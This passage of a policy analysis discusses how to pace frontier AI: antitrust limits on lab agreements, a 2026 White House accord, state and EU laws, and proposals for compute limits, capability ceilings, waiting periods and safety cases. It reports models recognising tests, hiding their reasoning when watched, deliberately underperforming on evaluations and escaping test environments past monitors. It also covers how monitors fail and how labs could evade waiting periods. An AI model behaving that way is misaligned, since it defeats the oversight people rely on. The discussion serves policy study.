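Subscribers would also find it hard to show harm, because they would have to prove that the defendants' models would have been better or arrived sooner without the alleged agreement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the suit, and three of the four defendants released new flagship models in November. OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer and autumn, but for its own reasons, and companies may legally act alike if each decides for itself.

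The plaintiffs' best evidence may be that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement could help the plaintiffs a lot if the labs discussed when to train or release models, but it helps little if they only discussed how to test them.

The suit was at its first stage when Stan and CBS News reported it. The class was only proposed, and no court had ruled on whether the alleged facts would amount to an illegal agreement.

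Even a weak suit can deter labs because so much money is at stake. If 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month for six months and an illegal agreement made the service 5% less valuable, they would lose $300 million, which the court would triple to $900 million in damages. A lab's lawyers might advise against a useful safety agreement even if they thought the lab would probably win.

### Whether labs should get an exemption

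Felstead argues that this fear already discourages collaboration that courts would probably allow. He suggests that Congress extend the cooperative research act to cover output limits that demonstrably reduce a risk. Such limits would have to be temporary, open and subject to review, and could apply only after a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets competitors share information about cyber threats.

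Officials could give labs some reassurance about antitrust without a new law. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and tell the participants how it would apply antitrust law to it. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether labs needed special protection. Most of the experts it quotes in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another argued that government regulation would be a better way to make AI safe than agreements between developers.

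It is reasonable to suspect that a safety agreement could be a cartel. In Gan's model, the common rule that slows the labs down maximises their joint payoff, so a cartel would choose it too. The rule is good for everyone else only because it also happens to reduce the danger. In Choi and colleagues' model, a cartel can even release unsafe products sooner than competitors would. A court or regulator would have to work out which kind of agreement it was examining, using evidence mostly from the labs.

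Labs would also find some restrictions more profitable than others. Agreeing to spend less on training would save them money even if it did nothing for safety, while agreeing to let in hostile inspectors would cost them money. If an exemption covered any restriction that labs described as a safety measure, they would have good reason to choose the ones that save money. Felstead's narrow version would be harder to abuse because labs would have to show that each restriction reduced a particular risk.

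But an exemption only allows labs to make an agreement. That would help labs that are in an assurance game and have no legal way to reassure each other. It would not force a careless lab to join, and that lab could gain customers while the others kept to the agreement.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the government offered the labs a different kind of arrangement, the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although both companies develop AI models.

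The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text of the accord, which commits each company to four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
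2. An internal team checks that the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also promise to meet to develop standards and best practices, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

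On December 3, officials met the six companies and set dates. CNA reported that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls by December 31, 2026. The controls must meet minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

These dates make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has hired an auditor as it promised, but it's harder for them to judge whether the auditor is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. The auditor also checks that the controls work as the company intended, so a company with undemanding controls could pass.

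Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A company that breaks it could still face legal consequences, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. A disappointing safety record alone would not be enough for either kind of case.

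The Accord also doesn't settle the antitrust problem. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. If the signatories used their meetings about standards to agree on a slower pace, they could not use the White House's encouragement to meet as a defense.

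Amodei signed and praised the Accord, but he argued in his November essay that it is not enough. His reason, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), is that a single company that breaks its voluntary commitments can endanger the public.

### Laws that already apply to frontier developers

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI safety, but some states have their own, and the European Union's AI Act covers any developer that sells in Europe. These laws define the most powerful models partly by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

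| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | More than 10^25 calculations, or a decision by the European Commission |
| Published safety policy | Required | Required | Not required in full, but developers must assess and reduce serious risks |
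| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required by the act itself, but the Commission can test a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |
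| Power to take a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with California's and New York's laws as transparency legislation, which mainly requires developers to disclose what they do.

California's law goes further in one respect, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes and lets the state fine a developer that doesn't. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

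A fine of $1 million means little to a leading lab. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $184 million a day, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A lab could easily gain more than the fine by releasing a model a day early, even if it were certain to be caught.

The EU can impose much larger fines, but they are capped at a share of the previous year's revenue, which can be small relative to what a fast-growing company now earns. The most Anthropic could have been fined in 2026 was 3% of its 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion, or $138 million. By the third quarter, it was taking in that much revenue every 18 hours. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is a stronger threat, since a lab would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted.

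The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. Under the code, outside evaluators should examine the riskiest models in most cases. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to Meta, which shows an advantage of backing a voluntary code with a law.

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. It would give Europeans little control over a model that an American lab used only for its own research, like the main model in the Hugging Face breach. California requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but the state can't order them to stop using them that way.

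### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei argued in June that transparency was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which need official approval before they can carry passengers. He proposed that independent testers examine models above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block a model's release, but only because of those risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

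His November essay goes further, and most of its five principles also cover models that a lab never releases.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks before it trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that it could share sensitive details with regulators or evaluators without publishing them.
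2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Testers would also try to steal the company's secrets to see how well it protects them.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to let them in.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
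5. **Pacing.** The law would slow capability gains that got too far ahead of safety. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), Amodei prefers conditions on dangerous capabilities to a cap on computing power, because they reward a company for improving its safety.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states be stricter. A company that followed the rules could still have to pay for harm it caused, as InfoCom reports. A company that knew it was exempt from lawsuits would have little reason to do more than the rules required.

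Letting a regulator block training would avoid the problem of setting fines high enough to deter labs. Suppose a lab would gain $500 million by skipping a test and has a 50% chance of being caught. Skipping the test would lose it money on average only if the fine were more than $1 billion. If the lab can't start training without the test, the regulator doesn't have to estimate the lab's gain.

The power to block a release works only if the regulator has the time and staff to decide. OpenAI has proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that under this plan the agency could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The rule would therefore be weakest when several labs released models at once,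 as three American labs did within ten days in November.

Other critics, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, doubt that testers would know what to block. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's potential dangers, and that labs could continue acting dangerously with official approval. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes them and describes a stricter alternative, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation.

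Their objection is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument against testing itself, because tests can catch some dangerous models even if they miss others. A regulator could also require the developer to show that a model is safe enough, so that the regulator doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. Such a rule would hold back more models when tests are less reliable.

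Anthropic's lobbying also gives reason to doubt that it will push for these principles. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI praises the essay but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October. He says the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now promises to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. The clearest test will be whether Anthropic supports a strict bill once someone writes one.

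Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have shown more interest in AI legislation than Republicans did, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But the White House may resist such legislation, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

### Hassabis's standards body

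Hassabis proposed a different approach in July 2026, a new American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry pays for and the federal government oversees. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

The proposed US standards body would start with voluntary reviews. Labs would share their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* quotes Hassabis as saying that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs if necessary.

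During the voluntary stage, a coordinated slowdown could raise the same antitrust problem as any other agreement between the labs. Congress could solve this by giving the body legal authority to order a slowdown. The federal oversight would also make it harder for the labs to use the body as a cartel. However, FINRA's example doesn't show that such a body can judge when an entire industry should slow down.

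Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, and exempt all others. With a compute threshold, a lab knows before training starts whether its model will be covered. But as methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less computing power, and may stay below the threshold. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but only once there is a model to test. A law that covered training as well as release would probably need both.

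The body would apply its rules to foreign and open-weight models too. In *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, ITPro doubts that foreign developers would submit to an American body, since their only incentive would be access to the American market. That incentive is weakest for a developer who gives away a model's weights, because Americans could download them from a site abroad.

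Hindustan Times' *Future is not yet written* reports that Altman called the plan thoughtful and that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. These members could counter the labs' influence, but the labs would still provide most of the funding.

### Who would control the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The media scholar Dave Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the labs to design the solution. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way.

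Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and backs the requirement with large fines. He also sees a problem with paying the evaluators. He argues that if they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees did for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there, while matching those salaries would require money from the people they were supposed to check. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts before both collapsed.

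Amodei's November proposal would address part of this by making evaluators compulsory, but it leaves open who should pay them. After the Enron scandal, Congress stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, and created a board, funded by compulsory fees, to inspect the auditors. Similar rules for AI would let a lab pay for evaluation without choosing or rewarding its own evaluator. They would also rule out some current arrangements, such as Anthropic's choice of an evaluator whose parent company is Anthropic's business partner.

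AI safety is a small field, so if a regulator hired only experienced evaluators, many of them would have worked for the labs or taken money from people close to the labs. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, accuses Anthropic of wanting oversight by institutions with financial and personal ties to the company, though much of its case is guilt by association. Requiring evaluators to disclose such ties and wait before moving to a lab would help, but it would make recruiting harder.

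Small companies complain instead that the frontier labs will write rules that keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports this argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, who says the frontier labs can afford large legal teams. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue on it, at its recent rate, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 20%.

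An exemption for smaller developers avoids most of this cost, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* presents Hassabis's exemption as a way to avoid accusations of regulatory capture. But a startup would lose the exemption when it reached the frontier, and would suddenly face the full burden. The government could soften this change by paying for the tests itself or charging developers according to revenue. If it raised the exemption threshold instead, a small developer could build a dangerous model without any checks.

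Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could shut it down. An administration with the power to block models could use it against a company it disliked. The White House has already used a similar power, temporarily banning exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to ITPro. Amodei's June proposal tried to limit abuse by letting the government act only on four specific risks. A right to appeal in court would also help, as long as a lab couldn't keep using a dangerous model during the appeal.

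Karpf fears rules too weak to restrain the labs, while Le Pogam fears rules too burdensome for anyone else to follow. Both could be right about the same law if it required a lot of paperwork but never stopped a large lab from training a model. A regulator could avoid this by imposing few requirements, applying them only to developers of the most capable models, and keeping the power to block training.

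Even such a law wouldn't reach foreign labs while they trained their models. The United States could keep a Chinese model off its market, but it couldn't make the developer test the model before training or stop people in China from using it for research.

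## What shared rules for AI research would have to say

A rule for labs in several countries would have to limit something measurable. There are at least five candidates, and people who want such a rule haven't agreed on one. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the problem with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". He worries that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version.

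| What the rule limits | What somebody has to measure | When it can first stop a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Calculations used in training | Before training |
| Capability | Scores on tests | After training, or earlier if the lab can forecast the scores |
| Speed of self-improvement | How much AI speeds up research, or how long a lab waits | Before a new model helps build the next one |
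| Work without required precautions | Whether the lab took them, and how well | Before training or internal use |
| Release | Test results and safeguards | Before customers get the model |

### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest part of AI research to measure. Frontier training takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and before a training run starts, the lab knows roughly how many calculations it will need. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international inspectorate for the largest projects and suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make it workable.

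A limit on computing power would have to specify which calculations count. If it covered only pretraining, a lab could put more computing power into reinforcement learning or let the finished model work longer on each problem. Amodei has conceded that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

Better methods also weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If they cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes ten times the legal limit today would fit under it in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, combines limits on training with chip tracking and restrictions on dangerous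 research. It accepts that the United States would give up its lead in AI and might leak sensitive information to inspectors.

A narrower rule could limit only the computing power that labs use to expand capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei mentions this option, though he prefers conditions on dangerous capabilities. One drawback is that labs would have to decide which of their own work counts as expanding capabilities. Research that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks, for example, makes the model both safer and more capable.

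### A ceiling on capability

A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports their argument that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman would hold back a system above the limit even if it passed an ordinary safety test, and they would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved.

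The limit would rise in steps, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants to base the steps on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. It calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), and a lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

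According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs calculate perplexity differently. Suppose two labs' models each give the same passage a total probability of 2^(−400). If one lab divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their models will have perplexities of 16 and 4, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Regulators could solve this by choosing the text themselves and scoring each model per character.

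It would be harder to stop labs from hiding what their models can do. Labs normally want high scores, but a lab close to a capability limit would want its model to look less capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within a limit based on perplexity and still gain dangerous capabilities. That is a good reason to use other tests as well, but a lab, or the model itself, could deliberately do badly on them.

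Perplexity also doesn't measure how much smarter than people a model is. Language models overtook humans at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still much worse than humans at most jobs. Someone would have to decide which human abilities to compare. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details matter a lot. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, a writer on AI, doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

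One big advantage of a perplexity limit is that a regulator could apply it before a lab trained the model. Labs can forecast a large model's perplexity quite accurately from much smaller training runs, which they can't do nearly as well for most dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI wants the first step to depend on monitorability, which is whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. That would give labs a reason to keep their models' reasoning readable. But the main way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's warning that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without showing it. If the method fails, labs should have to stop at the first step until they find another. OpenAI hasn't proposed an enforcer or a penalty for labs that carry on.

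### Speed limits and waiting periods

In 2023, OpenAI suggested that the world could limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Such a limit also requires a measure of capability, so it has the same problems as a ceiling. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes humans can stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but his approach depends on a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

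Another possibility is to measure how much AI speeds up a lab's research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. But such a figure depends on how fast the lab would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic has had to clarify its threshold for a doubling in the speed of progress because it was hard to define.

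A waiting period is simpler because an inspector only has to count days. Amodei proposes that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait considerably, and the rule would have narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work.

Anthropic's own rule is much weaker. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on the capabilities of future models. It can use the model immediately for safety, compliance and security work. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used straight away to develop its successor.

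An example with invented numbers shows what such waits could achieve. A lab has just trained a new model that does research twice as fast as the old one, so it would need 60 days to develop a successor instead of 120. Each later model takes the same amount of research to develop and doubles the speed again. The lab always uses the fastest model that has completed its wait.

| Waiting period | Days to first successor | To second | To third | To fourth | Total |
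|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 112.5 |
| 14 days | 67 | 37 | 22 | 14.5 | 140.5 |
| 60 days | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 210 |
| 90 days | 105 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 240 |

The 14-day wait delays the first successor by only seven days, because the old model keeps working during the wait. Its effect grows as research speeds up, and it almost doubles the time the fourth successor takes. The 90-day wait roughly doubles the total time, but each model still tends to take less time than the last. Amodei compares waiting periods to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, and in this example they slow progress without stopping it. Real training runs take time that AI can't easily shorten, so the waits would probably have less effect in practice.

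A lab could get around a waiting period in several ways. It could develop a series of models, none of them "significantly" more powerful than the one before. It could use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ended and the waiting period began. Unless the rule covered writing training data, the lab could also have the new model write data for its successor and argue that this wasn't research.

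The exception for safety work is useful but hard to police. If a new model finds a flaw in the lab's training software while checking its security, fixing the flaw may speed up all of the lab's research. Embedded evaluators could check how staff used the model, but they would need access to the lab's internal logs.

A lab may also lose little by waiting if it would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway. Anthropic's rule is a sensible first step, and extending an existing rule is easier than inventing one in an emergency. But 14 days may not be long enough to understand a much more capable model.

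### Safety cases before training

Altman has called for tools to make development itself safer, because labs designed their earlier frameworks mainly for finished models. One is a safety case that a lab has to make before frontier reinforcement learning, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. At the UN Security Council in September, Altman went further and said nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports.

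A safety case divides a claim into parts and gives evidence for each. To argue that a training run won't harm outsiders, a lab might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will catch it if it does, and that staff will then stop it in time. The lab has to test every part. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, monitors raised the alarm promptly but staff were slow to stop the work.

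The parts also have to fail independently, or their separate failure rates can understate the combined risk. Suppose a model gets past the barriers around it in one run out of 100, and the monitors miss one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, the model escapes unnoticed in one run out of 1,000. But if any model good enough to get past the barriers can also fool the monitors, it escapes unnoticed in one run out of 100.

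A regulator can easily check whether a lab has written a safety case, but judging whether the argument is good takes expertise and access. Altman and Brockman admit that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". A lab that wants to start a training run has an incentive to judge its own case generously. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz raises a similar worry about the risk reports Amodei wants to require. He says he doesn't know how to specify one that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they chose to try.

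Aviation has examples of both carelessness and concealment. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Homeland Security News Wire notes that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max. An independent reviewer might catch mistakes like those in the Nimrod case, but can't assess a danger that the developer conceals.

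Even an honest safety case can leave out a capability that nobody expected the model to gain during training. A lab could partly deal with this by pausing training at intervals to test the model and update the case. It would also have to be willing to abandon a run it had already spent a lot of money on.

### Conditions for release

Rules are easiest to enforce at release, because a lab can't sell a model to millions of people in secret. A rule can require outsiders to test the model first and the lab to install safeguards. It would also have to cover early access for selected customers, or a lab could avoid it by calling its first months of sales a preview.

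Tests are becoming less reliable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra could recognise a test about half the time. It also wrote much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI released Astra after the testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

Suppose a test would catch 90% of dangerous models, but those models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 45% of them. A rule for release therefore has to specify what happens when the results are inconclusive. Requiring the lab to prove that its model is safe would also give the lab a strong reason to invest in better tests.

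Conditions for release don't cover anything a lab does before it sells a model, including internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face breach and the use of unreleased models to automate research. They are most useful against misuse by customers. They are also essential for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

Several rules together would be harder to evade than any one of them, although labs could still exploit the definitions. A compute threshold could identify the training runs that need a safety case, and a waiting period could give outsiders time to test a new model before the lab used it to help build the next one.

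### Amodei's four levels of agreement with China

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last step of its plan. It divides possible agreements with China into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The ban on using AI for biological weapons is the narrowest rule and would require both governments to give up the least, since each has already renounced these weapons by treaty. Each would have to keep its own scientists from using AI for this purpose and make its labs block such requests from anyone else. Blocking requests would be hardest with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The ban could help prevent one terrible misuse of AI, but it would not help prevent a loss of control, because it would not slow AI research.

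The two governments could go slightly further than setting up their incident channel without slowing research. They could also use their talks to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them, as the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends. Both would then be better prepared to slow down if they later decided to.

The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. Both countries would have to agree on what counts as a new frontier model and what work it may not do, and they would need some view of what happens inside each other's labs. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions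 about recipes. According to *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post on A Plebe's Site, Amodei expects a speed limit to be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to advance AI.

A full pause is the most demanding level. The two countries would have to define which work stops, make sure that no third country continues it, and agree on the conditions for resuming it. A pause would avoid the need to measure speed, but each side would still have to distinguish forbidden training from ordinary use of existing models.

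It is unclear how much Amodei wants the highest level. One of his objections to a pause, that authoritarian states might get ahead, doesn't apply if China pauses too. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant, and suspects he would not.

Amodei also wants the United States to tighten chip controls on China while seeking its cooperation. The New Indian Express criticises this combination using a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. By the newspaper's account, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. That is a reason to share evidence of danger with Beijing. But chip controls could still gain time in practice if they slowed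 the sprint.

### Who has to take part

Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats this as a very complex form of arms control. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai infers from Anthropic's statement that both the United States and China would have to join.

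The number of other labs that have to join depends on how much time the agreement is supposed to gain. Suppose the leading labs are a year away from a dangerous capability and agree to work at half speed, so that they will take two years. A lab outside the agreement is nine months behind them and keeps going at full speed, so it gets there in 21 months, before any of the leaders. The agreement has delayed the first dangerous system by nine months, and the leaders have lost their lead.

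If developers outside an agreement keep their pace, the agreement can gain no more time than the leaders' head start over the nearest outsider. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so gaining that time would require China to join or something else to slow it down. Slowing American labs would help somewhat by giving Chinese developers less to copy, but an American agreement alone probably wouldn't gain two years.

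Shared rules would have to cover more participants as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. If a dangerous system costs $10 billion to develop today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $310 million in five years and $10 million in ten. A few companies and governments can spend $10 billion on a project, many more can spend $310 million, and a rich individual can spend $10 million. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders gave falling costs and the growing number of developers as reasons why stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" (Cuthbertson, 2023, *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*).

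A rule that only limits how fast the most advanced models improve needs fewer participants than a permanent ban, because the most advanced models of the day remain too expensive for most developers to build. But the longer progress is held at a fixed level, the more developers can reach that level. An agreement between a few large labs to stop there might work for a year and fail after ten, even if none of them broke it.

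*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Including chipmaking countries makes sense even if they have no frontier lab, because they could help keep chips from developers who refuse to join.

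National rules also have to adapt to falling costs. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models with dangerous capabilities and using revenue and spending thresholds to identify very large developers. It based the thresholds on the resources currently needed to train a potentially dangerous model. If regulators don't lower the spending threshold as costs fall, a small developer could eventually build such a model without being large enough for the rules to apply.

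### Two precedents from biology

The pause in DNA research before the 1975 Asilomar conference is the most encouraging precedent for a shared research rule. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiments, and other genetic research continued. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside cells.

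About seven months into the pause, scientists at Asilomar replaced it with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed rules for the researchers it funded, and later relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

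Several things that helped at Asilomar are missing in AI.

- Biologists could name the dangerous experiments and set them aside. Training a general-purpose model can improve its medical knowledge and its ability to design a weapon at the same time.
- Most of the researchers depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Frontier labs get their money from investors and customers.
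- The biotechnology industry had barely begun. A seven-month pause now could cost a leading lab billions of dollars in revenue and its place at the frontier.
- Scientists had a plausible way to contain the organisms they were worried about. OpenAI's models have already escaped from a test environment, and nobody can yet give strong assurances about more capable ones.

Frontier AI has one advantage, because far fewer organisations can do the work. Biologists also had a reason to keep the pause, since an accident could have led to much harsher laws for all of them. AI labs have the same reason, but Asilomar doesn't show that this would be strong enough when so much money is at stake.

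The birth of gene-edited children in 2018 is a less encouraging precedent. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also prohibited it. He Jiankui, a biophysicist working in Shenzhen, went ahead and announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later.

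Almost every other scientist who could have done this had held back, so the norm clearly had some force. But the technique was cheap and widely known, so one person who thought the benefits outweighed the risks was enough to break the norm, as in the unilateralist's curse. Some scientists abroad knew of his plans and did not stop him. A shared rule for AI should therefore require people who learn of a violation to report it, and protect them when they do.

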